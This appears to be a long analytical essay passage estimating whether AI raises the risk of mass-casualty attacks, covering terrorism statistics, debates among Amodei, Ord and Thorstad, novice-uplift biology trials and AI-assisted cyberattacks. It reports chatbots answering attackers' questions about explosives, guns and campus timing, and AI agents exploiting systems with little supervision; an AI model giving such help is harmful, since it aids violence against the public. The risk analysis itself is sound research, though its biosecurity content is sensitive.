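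Practice matters for ordinary violence as well. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) found that groups tend to attack more often, and kill more people per attack, before an attack that kills at least 21. One possible reason is that they improve with practice. Lone attackers seldom get to attack again, since only about one in five of those in the HSToday data escaped.

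Aum also planned poorly. While its leaders were working on germs, they looked into earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. AI could draw up a better plan and remind an attacker what to do next. But a group like Aum might ignore good advice, since it sprayed its toxin around Tokyo even after tests on mice had shown no effect.

The need for secrecy hinders groups. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators would trace the orders. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Members may also quarrel, lose their nerve or inform on the others, as RISE's recruits did. Aum murdered a follower who wanted to leave. A lone attacker avoids these problems but, as Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* explains, has to choose the target, gather supplies, scout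 the location and carry out the attack without help. The lack of help is probably the obstacle that AI could reduce most, though the attacker would still have to run errands and do laboratory work.

AI does much less to help attackers avoid arrest. They still have to buy things, store them somewhere and behave normally in front of relatives. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the scrutiny of a commercial AI service, but can still be caught while doing any of these things.

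Most attackers never try unconventional weapons. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons featured in only 0.2 percent of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*. Guns, knives and bombs are familiar, and attackers know they work. After Aum's biological weapons failed, its leader Shoko Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. AI could make an unconventional weapon seem more practical, but it could also help someone plan a shooting, which might strengthen the preference for guns.

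Many attackers have aims that mass death would not serve. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to test a way of keeping voters at home during a local election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed no one. Better tools do not change such aims. Conversely, Jefftk argues that people who want human extinction may be missing from the record because they would see a small attack as causing suffering with no benefit.

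### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

Deaths from terrorism have a *heavy-tailed distribution*, meaning that a few very large events account for most of them. Martens and colleagues found that the deadliest 1 percent of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database caused 32 percent of the deaths, and the 3.5 percent with at least 21 victims caused half.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average death toll was 4.35 and the largest was 2,749, in New York on 11 September. They found that the larger attacks fit a *power law*, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to

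x^(−α)

with α close to 2.4. To show how strange such a distribution is, they imagine that Americans' heights followed a power law with about the same average as now. Some 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The formula describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is (x/10)^(−1.4), because adding up all the larger attacks reduces the exponent's magnitude by one. Weighting each attack by its deaths reduces it by one more, so attacks that kill at least x people account for (x/10)^(−0.4) of the deaths.

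| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks that kill at least 10 | Share of their deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 4% | 40% |
| At least 1,000 | 0.16% | 16% |

An average taken over a short period is therefore unreliable, and usually too low, because the period probably misses the rare attacks that kill the most people. Spaaij's figure of 0.62 deaths per lone attack came from 198 attacks that killed 123 people. The Norwegian attacker killed 77 people the year after the data ended. Including him would have raised the average by more than 60 percent, to about 1.

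The problem is worse for chemical and biological weapons. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19 such attacks that killed or injured anyone, and estimated α at about 1.5. When α is 2 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the observed average tends to keep rising as more data come in. But this estimate of α is too fragile to use for prediction, because the Tokyo subway attack accounts for about 96 percent of the casualties in those 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues say the database overstated its toll.

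Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as 11 September was between 1968 and 2007. They removed 11 September from the data and fitted a curve to the other attacks. With a power law, each deadly attack had about a 1-in-37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. There were 13,274 deadly attacks in that period, so the expected number of attacks that large was 0.36, and the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30 percent. Other curves that also fitted the data gave between 11 and 35 percent, so an attack on that scale was unlikely in any given decade but not very surprising over forty years.

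They also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. None occurred, but this barely tests the method, because even at the highest estimate, a decade without such an attack was more likely than not.

At the same rate of attacks, extending the power law to a million deaths gives one such attack about every 60,000 years. That figure is not reliable, because a million deaths is more than 300 times the largest toll in the data. The data also combine every kind of attacker and consist almost entirely of attacks with bombs, guns and fire. To kill a million people, an amateur would need a weapon that works differently, most plausibly a contagious pathogen, and the history of conventional terrorism is little evidence of how likely that is.

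### What an absence of attacks can prove

No low-resource actor has killed a million people. To see how reassuring that is, suppose such attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This chance is 5 percent when rT equals −ln(0.05), which is very nearly 3. After T years without an attack, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore

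r ≈ 3/T

Fifty years without an attack give an upper bound of 6 percent on the annual rate, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would have been below 5 percent. The absence of attacks alone cannot rule out a rate of 6 percent, but it does not make that rate likely.

| True yearly rate | Chance of no attack in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 6% | 5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

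Annual attack rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent would both probably have produced the same record of no attacks. If each attack killed a million people, a 6 percent annual rate would mean an expected 60,000 deaths a year, about 11 times the annual average in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2011. A 0.1 percent rate would mean 1,000.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) shows how an empty record can mislead. In 1864 nobody had ever assassinated a US president, so a forecast based only on history would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. The formula would instead have given an upper bound of 4 percent a year, based on the 75 years since George Washington took office. That rate implies an average of 1.6 assassinations in 40 years and about a 22 percent chance of three or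 more. But the formula assumes a constant rate, and a civil war had just made the presidency more dangerous. AI could likewise make past attacks a poor guide to future ones.

Failed attempts give a similar upper bound on P. None of the 28 biological attacks or attempts on START's list killed more than a handful of people. If they are typical, the chance that such an attempt kills many people is below about 3/28, or 11 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The true value is probably much lower, because most of the attempts were crude. The 28 attempts were spread over 35 years. If AI raised the rate to eight a year without improving the attempts, a P at the upper bound would mean nearly one mass-casualty attack a year, and a P of one in a thousand would mean one every 125 years.

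## Whether ability and the wish to kill go together

Few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause mass death. One possible explanation is that ability and motive are *negatively correlated*, meaning that people who have one are less likely than average to have the other. Amodei argued in January 2026 that someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to risk all that to kill strangers.

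Amodei fears that AI will break the link between ability and restraint. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting today but probably cannot release a plague. An AI system might guide that person through the work over weeks or months, the way technical support helps a customer fix a computer. The loner would then be as capable as a virologist but lack the reasons a virologist has for restraint.

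### What a correlation would do

An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter whether ability and the wish to kill go together. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people want to kill on a mass scale, and 8 million, or one in a thousand, have the training to do it.

| | Want to kill on a mass scale | Do not want to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the training | 1 | 7,999,999 | 8 million |
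| Lack the training | 7,999 | About 7.992 billion | 7.992 billion |
| Total | 8,000 | About 8 billion | 8 billion |

Only the one person in the top left cell is dangerous. If training and motive were unrelated, one in a thousand of the 8,000, or eight people, would have the training. The table has one because it assumes that trained people are an eighth as likely as average to want mass death.

If AI made training unnecessary, all 8,000 would become dangerous, which is 8,000 times as many as before. The correlation accounts for only a factor of eight. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the number of untrained people, and would apply even if having a doctorate were unrelated to character. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends less on the correlation than his wording suggests.

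The expected harm from loners using AI depends on whether training is the only thing they lack. If an attack still took a year of steady work, and only one in a hundred of the willing could keep that up, training alone would not enable the other ninety-nine.

| What an attack requires | People both willing and able |
|---|---|
| Training, if it is unrelated to motive | 8 |
| Training, if trained people are an eighth as likely to be willing | 1 |
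| A year of steady work but no training | 80 |
| Neither | 8,000 |

The absence of successful attacks is little help in distinguishing between the top two rows. If each dangerous person made an attempt every 20 years on average, and one attempt in 100 succeeded, eight people would between them succeed about once every 250 years, and one person about once every 2,000. Fifty years without a success is likely in both cases. Evidence about the correlation has to come from more ordinary violence, where there are enough attackers to count.

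### Engineers among militants

Much of that evidence goes against Amodei. For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found information on the education of 284, of whom 196 (69 percent) had at least started higher education, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12 percent in the Arab world in the 1980s.

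The field of study was known for 178 of the 196 militants. Of these, 78 (44 percent) had studied engineering, compared with 18 percent of male students in their home countries. Engineers were overrepresented across groups and nationalities, except among Saudis.

An engineer cannot necessarily grow a virus, so people with more relevant degrees matter too. Of the 178 educated militants, 23 (13 percent) had studied medicine, pharmacology or a basic science. Around 10 percent of male students in Egypt and Jordan studied these subjects, so this training was about as common among educated militants as among students. Because students and graduates were so over-represented among militants, someone with a medical or scientific education was probably more likely than an average person to become a militant, which is the opposite of what Amodei's account would predict.

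Low-ranking militants get less press coverage and may be less educated, so 69 percent is probably too high, though this would not obviously affect the mix of subjects they studied. Joining a militant group also differs from wanting to kill a million people, and most of these groups had political aims. Militants were still a tiny share of all engineers.

There is evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but Amodei argues that this reflects who succeeds. If 100 educated and 900 uneducated people wanted to carry out a difficult attack, and half of the educated but only 1 percent of the uneducated were able to, the successful attackers would be 50 educated people and nine uneducated people. Anyone who studied only the successful attackers would conclude that educated people are more likely to want to kill, even though most of the people who wanted to were uneducated.

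The reasoning is sound, but it fits these data poorly. Most of the attacks used simple technology, and Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups chose recruits for their technical skill. They also doubt that groups with many engineers were more destructive. The IRA and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers killed a great many people, though their members were largely poorly educated and working-class.

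However, groups may have selected for temperament. An al-Qaeda document from the late 1980s said members should ideally have a college degree, and a training manual for jihadists called for discipline, patience and intelligence. An organisation that turns away unstable applicants will have stable members even if many unstable people want to join.

Gambetta and Hertog's data on the West fit Amodei's picture better. Among 265 Islamic extremists involved in attacks or plots there, they could identify only 33 (12.5 percent) with any higher education. About a fifth had a criminal background, and all 38 whose jobs they could trace worked outside the professions. Engineers were still over-represented, making up 13 of the 22 whose degree subject was known. Perhaps the organisations in the Muslim world could choose among recruits, while small Western cells took whoever was available. If so, the Western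 plotters are the better guide to low-resource actors, and most of them did not have promising careers.

Gambetta and Hertog prefer to explain the engineers by a combination of frustrated ambition in Muslim countries and a mindset marked by dislike of ambiguity and desire for an orderly society. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 percent of male social scientists. Left-wing terrorist groups had almost no engineers, and there were none among 17 members of West Germany's Red Army Faction with known higher education. In their later book, *Engineers of jihad*, they report that social scientists and humanities students were prominent in left-wing extremism.

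This suggests that the correlation between skill and the wish to kill varies by cause. Different causes attract different kinds of people, so we cannot use data on jihadists to predict who would join a movement for human extinction.

### Skilled killers

Amodei acknowledges that capable people sometimes kill. He names the mathematician Kaczynski, the anthrax researcher Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual. He also thinks capable attackers are harder to catch; Kaczynski evaded capture for nearly 20 years.

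Amodei mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo, the virologist in charge of Aum's biological programme, the leader of the cult. The leader was Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher. The mistake matters because Asahara supplied the motive and Endo the training, and neither needed both. Even if skilled people rarely wish to kill, that gives little protection against a group that can combine one member's wishes with another's skills. Amodei fears that AI could do for a loner what Endo was supposed to do for Asahara.

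A good career is also weaker protection than he implies. Airline pilots have a lot to lose, yet about one in a million deliberately crashes a plane each year. Most of them seem to have wanted mainly to die, but they show that some people who succeed in a demanding profession are still willing to kill a hundred others.

Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), who works on detecting engineered pandemics, expects ability to correlate positively with the motive that worries him most, the belief that the world would be better without humans, either because of what they do to nature or because ending humanity would end suffering. He thinks this view is disproportionately common among "serious engineering-minded folks" who are willing to trust moral arithmetic, and he believes some of them could work carefully in secret for years. He gives no data, and holding this belief is very different from being willing to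 kill people.

If Kaufman is right, the danger was already greater than Amodei thinks, and AI adds less to it, because people with both the skill and the motive are a threat without its help. The people AI newly enables would be less willing on average than the specialists, so the risk would grow more slowly than the number of people able to act. Kaufman expects attacks to require less and less talent, which would bring in more people who share the belief but are less capable.

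### Why attackers might not use what is available

Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that violent people might not use AI to make biological weapons even if it could help them do so. An attacker could easily catch the disease, and could not control who else caught it. Releasing a pathogen doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. And months of careful work may take more patience than most disturbed people have.

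Past attacks support the objection, since nearly all attackers used guns, knives, vehicles or bombs, including many who could have tried something deadlier. Amodei adds that the types of murder people commit go in and out of fashion. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He knows of no technological change that caused the shift. This suggests that a new capability may go unused for years, but also that a method nobody favours today could become popular without warning.

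He nonetheless considers propensity "very flimsy protection". He argues that disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and that terrorists with an ideology will put in the time, as the hijackers of 11 September did. The wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", and he thinks it probably will sooner or later, even if it is extremely rare.

The hijackers are a poor example for an argument about loners. They had al-Qaeda's money and planning behind them, and three of the four pilots had studied engineering. Their example shows only that organised and educated people can be patient. If most people patient enough to use AI for an attack are like them, Amodei's argument is a reason to worry more about terrorist organisations than about disturbed loners.

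The claim that the motive need arise only once also leaves out failed attempts and timing. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the motive has to arise about 100 times on average before an attack succeeds. And "sooner or later" could mean next year or in a thousand years, and in a thousand years better vaccines and detection would probably exist.

Amodei's more careful statement is easier to defend. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk "across millions of people and a few years". Suppose this means five million people over five years, or 25 million person-years, and that a serious risk is 10 percent. The yearly chance that a given person carries out a successful attack then need only be about one in 250 million. If q, the yearly chance that a person tries, is one in a million, one attempt in 250 must succeed. If q is one in 100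 million, 40 percent of attempts must succeed, which is hard to believe of amateurs.

That range for q comes mainly from people who used a plane, a car or a gun. The chance that someone would spend months on a pathogen is presumably lower, perhaps much lower. Amodei's conclusion is therefore reasonable if AI either makes amateurs fairly competent or makes the work much less tedious, but doubtful if AI continues only to advise people who have to do everything themselves.

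### When software supplies the patience

The AI that Amodei mainly has in mind would do more than advise. His definition of "powerful AI" includes the ability to work on its own for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments. Kaufman similarly imagines a future model that arranges for outside companies to do much of the work. In the invented example above, removing the year of steady work as well as the training raised the number of dangerous people from 80 to 8,000.

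Delegating the work to an AI agent could also let an attack started in a bad week continue after the mood has passed. Someone doing the work themselves can abandon an attack just by stopping, as most angry people presumably do, but they would have to cancel an agent. The attacker would probably still have to take the last steps in person, which leaves a final chance to back out.

Getting other people to do the work is risky for the attacker, because a supplier may become suspicious. So far, suppliers' suspicion has been a weak check on gene synthesis. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that no US federal rule requires them to screen orders. Mandatory screening would restore some of the protection that AI removes, because it does not depend on how patient or skilled the customer is.

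Automation would not remove the other reasons to avoid pathogens, which would still endanger the attacker and be impossible to aim. Some killers also want to be present and seen, and an attack that software prepares out of sight offers them little of that. Automation therefore matters most for people who care only about the number of deaths. These include Kaufman's believers in extinction, whom neither the tedium nor the danger was likely to stop anyway.

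### A growing pool of able people

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion to Amodei's without making any claim about personality. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates a one-in-30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. His estimate for natural pandemics is one in 10,000.

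In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that students can use techniques that required a Nobel-calibre scientist only a few years earlier. He thinks the delay was about one year for CRISPR gene editing and for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. As a technique spreads, the pool of people that could include someone omnicidal becomes "thousands or millions of times larger". Omnicidal groups are perhaps the least likely source of catastrophe at present because they have so little power, but he guesses that over the whole century such people and groups account for more of the one-in-30 risk than biological warfare by states.

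In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) finds almost no argument for the figure. Ord's book asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo is able to cause a global pandemic. Thorstad, also a philosopher, replies that questions are not arguments. He says Ord needed to show that biotechnology will soon let such groups cause an existential catastrophe, but instead gave evidence that some groups might want to. Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, and says most experts doubt that amateurs could engineer radically new pathogens.

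Thorstad is right that Ord's argument is missing a step. If nobody could kill all of humanity before, a thousandfold increase in the number of people who can edit a gene does not produce anyone who can. Amodei's correlation weakens the argument further, because the newcomers in Ord's examples are biology students, who have supervisors and careers to think about. AI, however, could give people of every kind the ability to do such work.

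But Thorstad's argument is about existential catastrophe. Killing a million people would be far easier than killing everybody, so the weak support for Ord's estimate of one in 30 does not show that a smaller attack is unlikely. The sceptical experts Thorstad quotes on synthetic biology were also writing before anyone could ask a language model for help.

The historical record cannot settle this dispute, because even with a one-in-30 risk spread evenly over a century, there would be about a 98 percent chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe. People who find Ord's figure much too high have to argue from what biology allows, as Thorstad mostly does, rather than from humanity's survival so far.

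### Outside past experience

Kaufman argues that past attacks are the wrong evidence because the attacks he fears are "out-of-distribution", a machine-learning term for cases unlike the data a system learned from. He expects technology to keep reducing the knowledge, talent, resources and motivation that an attack requires, until an individual or small group could kill everyone with a pathogen. Once that is feasible, he thinks, it will attract people who would never have carried out a smaller attack, because they would see a few thousand deaths as suffering for nothing.

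This is a good reason not to extrapolate from past death tolls to the end of the world. Most terrorists use violence to put pressure on governments or frighten the public, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people with no political demands. The argument is also hard to test, because we would see no trace of such people whether it is right or they do not exist.

The scarcity of failed attempts to wipe out humanity is modest evidence that few people want to do so strongly enough to act. Attackers often overestimate their own ability, as the two students in RISE did when they planned to kill nearly everyone. If thousands of people wanted humanity gone, a few dozen should by now have convinced themselves that they could manage it, and failed. Kallenborn and Ackerman's search for omnicidal movements found only a handful of plots that came close to being omnicidal, and most of the plotters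 hoped for survivors. The evidence is only modest because some failures will have gone unnoticed, and Kaufman's careful engineers would be less prone to overconfidence than teenagers.

Old data are useful for estimating how many people want to kill strangers, because that number has changed slowly, though the methods they favor can change faster. Once AI does part of the work, old data on how often amateurs succeed are much less useful. There are no data on the harm done by a contagious weapon in the hands of a small group.

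### The fate of a bet

Rees and Pinker disagreed about this use of history when they made their bet on a million casualties. Pinker argued that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". Rees replied that a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, as happens in financial markets. After Covid-19, the result of the bet depended on where the virus came from.

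In 2022 they finally agreed on a rule. According to Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies declared a laboratory origin more likely than not by the end of 2024. Pinker explained in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator (2024), that they took the criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus because their original terms were too vague. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to "No", so Pinker won.

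The result is better evidence of how the agencies behaved than of where the virus came from. Most of them had expressed no opinion, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, so he expected to win the bet even though he thought he had probably lost on the facts. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory leak.

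Weeks after the deadline, the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). This statement would not have counted even before the deadline, since the CIA is not a public health agency. Members of a World Health Organization expert group reached a different view in June 2025. They say in *COVID's origins*, an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

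If the virus did escape from a laboratory, skilled people with no wish to kill anyone caused millions of deaths. A negative correlation between ability and the wish to kill does not prevent such accidents, and they may become more common as more people gain the ability, even if those people mean well.

Rees's original reasons for the bet are more informative about deliberate attacks. He expected that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. Suppose a million people had that ability from 2018 to 2020. Three million person-years would then have passed without a known deliberate catastrophe, which would put the yearly chance that someone with the ability causes one below about one in a million, with 95 percent confidence. If only 3,000 people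 had the ability, the same three years would only put that chance below about one in 3,000.

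## How much AI has helped unskilled attackers so far

Researchers can partly test whether AI makes amateurs dangerous by giving novices a difficult task and comparing those who have a chatbot with those who have only the internet. Police and court records also document a few violent attackers who consulted chatbots. Cybercriminals are far more numerous, and many already use AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

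In summer 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of hands-on work done with help from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from a known genetic sequence.

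The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them, while experts and forecasters surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots didn't help, but much better evidence that they didn't turn most novices into competent virologists.

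Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner on average. That time saving matters in Clymer and colleagues' model because shorter projects attract people who are less patient. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that chatbots raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

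A modest gain at each step could add up over a long project. If a beginner's chance at each of ten independent steps rose from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all ten would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 35. The trial shows little sign of such an effect. The estimated gain for completing all three central tasks was a factor of 1.3, slightly less than for a typical single task. Perhaps the chatbots helped least with the hardest tasks, which determine who completes all three. But the estimate for all three tasks is also too uncertain to rule out a doubling.

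More than half of the people without chatbots taught themselves to keep cells alive, although the researchers had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make this difficult. Beginners can apparently learn some techniques from videos and practice, so anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier should ask which techniques require it.

The trial also gave participants much that an attacker would have to find. They had an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and hourly pay, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to carry one project from start to finish. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Disturbed loners working at home would presumably succeed less often, with or without AI.

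### Novices answering questions

Chatbots helped much more in a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered many written questions over two months, alternating between having chatbots and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, with or without chatbots.

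Access to chatbots raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28 percent with chatbots and 5 percent without them, while expert virologists without chatbots scored 22 percent.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive than it looks. Most of the written answers also came from ten people, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about how much novices differ. On a separate molecular biology test, the experts still scored higher, at 33 percent to 25 percent.

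Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of the participants with chatbots showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. That is worrying, but the participants used models from early and mid-2025, and the test questions might not have looked malicious. A person who openly asked for help with an attack could have had more trouble.

### Why the results differ

In a written test, a chatbot can do all the work. The best chatbots often scored higher alone than novices did with a chatbot's help. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49 percent, almost twice the score of novices with chatbots. Novices could therefore have improved their scores by copying more. Copying is less useful in a laboratory, where somebody still has to carry out the instructions and notice when something goes wrong.

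Novices also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the laboratory trial, chatbots often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. The people using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. A specialist would have caught some of the mistakes. People who used the chatbots more heavily were no more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive, so the low success rate probably wasn't just because people underused the tool.

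Both groups in the laboratory also rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys more than reading about it. A chatbot adds little where a video already teaches the skill, so measured uplift depends on what else people can use. One result in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this explanation. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for a long virology task, and people without chatbots did about as well as those with them (58 and 53 percent), though mistakes in running the task make this result less reliable.

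The two studies don't contradict each other, because a chatbot could greatly improve a plan while only slightly improving the chance of completing the work. In the formula, P is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, so the laboratory result is more relevant, though neither study measured P directly.

### Newer models

The models in both studies are well over a year old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. The factor of 2.6 at the top of Hong and colleagues' range is therefore not an upper limit on how much AI can help today. They also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back, and that future tools could connect a chatbot to automated laboratory equipment.

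Developers have treated uncertainty about how much their models help novices as a reason for stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to the model. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

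These decisions are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a company that waited for proof that novices could complete an attack might get it too late. But a precaution is weak evidence that the danger already exists, and a high score for a written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

### Violent attackers who used chatbots

On 1 January 2025, an active-duty US Army soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to buy what he needed. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity.

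The soldier belonged to the Special Forces, so he is a poor example of AI giving an unskilled person new abilities. A search engine could have answered most of his questions, and ChatGPT may have saved him only some time. He also did less harm than many bombers did before chatbots existed.

The man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives, according to an FBI affidavit. The bombing killed him and injured four other people. The affidavit also describes an accomplice who helped in ways a chatbot could not, by sending him large amounts of a chemical and visiting him for about two weeks, during which the two experimented together. The bomber had been interested in explosives for years, so it is hard to say what the AI added.

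Later investigations found chatbots in the histories of people who attacked with familiar weapons.

| Attack | Main weapon | Killed, apart from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle bomb | 0 |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Gun | 2 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Vehicle bomb | 0 |
| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Gun | 8 |

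In the Florida case, the state's attorney general said chat logs showed that ChatGPT had answered questions about guns and about when the campus would be busy. OpenAI said the information was publicly available. In Finland, police found that a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls had used ChatGPT during months of preparation. A student can see for himself when a campus is busy, and a knife attack requires no technical help. If the chatbots made a difference in these cases, it may have been because the attackers had something to talk to while planning, rather than because they learned anything from it.

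The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed more people than the others combined. In June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account because of conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police but decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold. A victim's family has alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped with the planning. Whatever the court decides, the case shows that using a commercial chatbot can expose an attacker, but this helps prevent an attack only if someone acts on the warning.

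Five publicised cases cannot show how often AI helps attackers. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some murderers would have used them even if they were no help. Investigators may also miss chats on private computers, and the table would not include people whom a chatbot discouraged. The attackers in these cases stuck to guns, knives and bombs. None of them attempted the kind of attack that most worries the AI companies, which fits the objection that violent people may not want the weapons needed for one.

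### Cybercrime as a live test

Cybercrime is the closest thing to a real-world test of what happens when AI helps many willing attackers. A criminal can try again after a failure, and AI can carry out nearly every step on a computer. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* that AI would lower the barrier to entry for novice criminals and almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years.

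By November 2026 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The effects ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems. The agency attributed the rise to attack frameworks used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) calls these "agentic offensive frameworks". They let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them with little supervision, and security companies had designed such tools for authorised tests.

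The NCSC gave no count of attacks and said that none of the weaknesses were new. It also said that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, but did give "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible if uplift means achieving more with the same methods.

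The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December 2026, titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*. (A presidential order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) It describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted. Another US agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

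Companies in Japan must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, a national regulator. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access, gives monthly totals.

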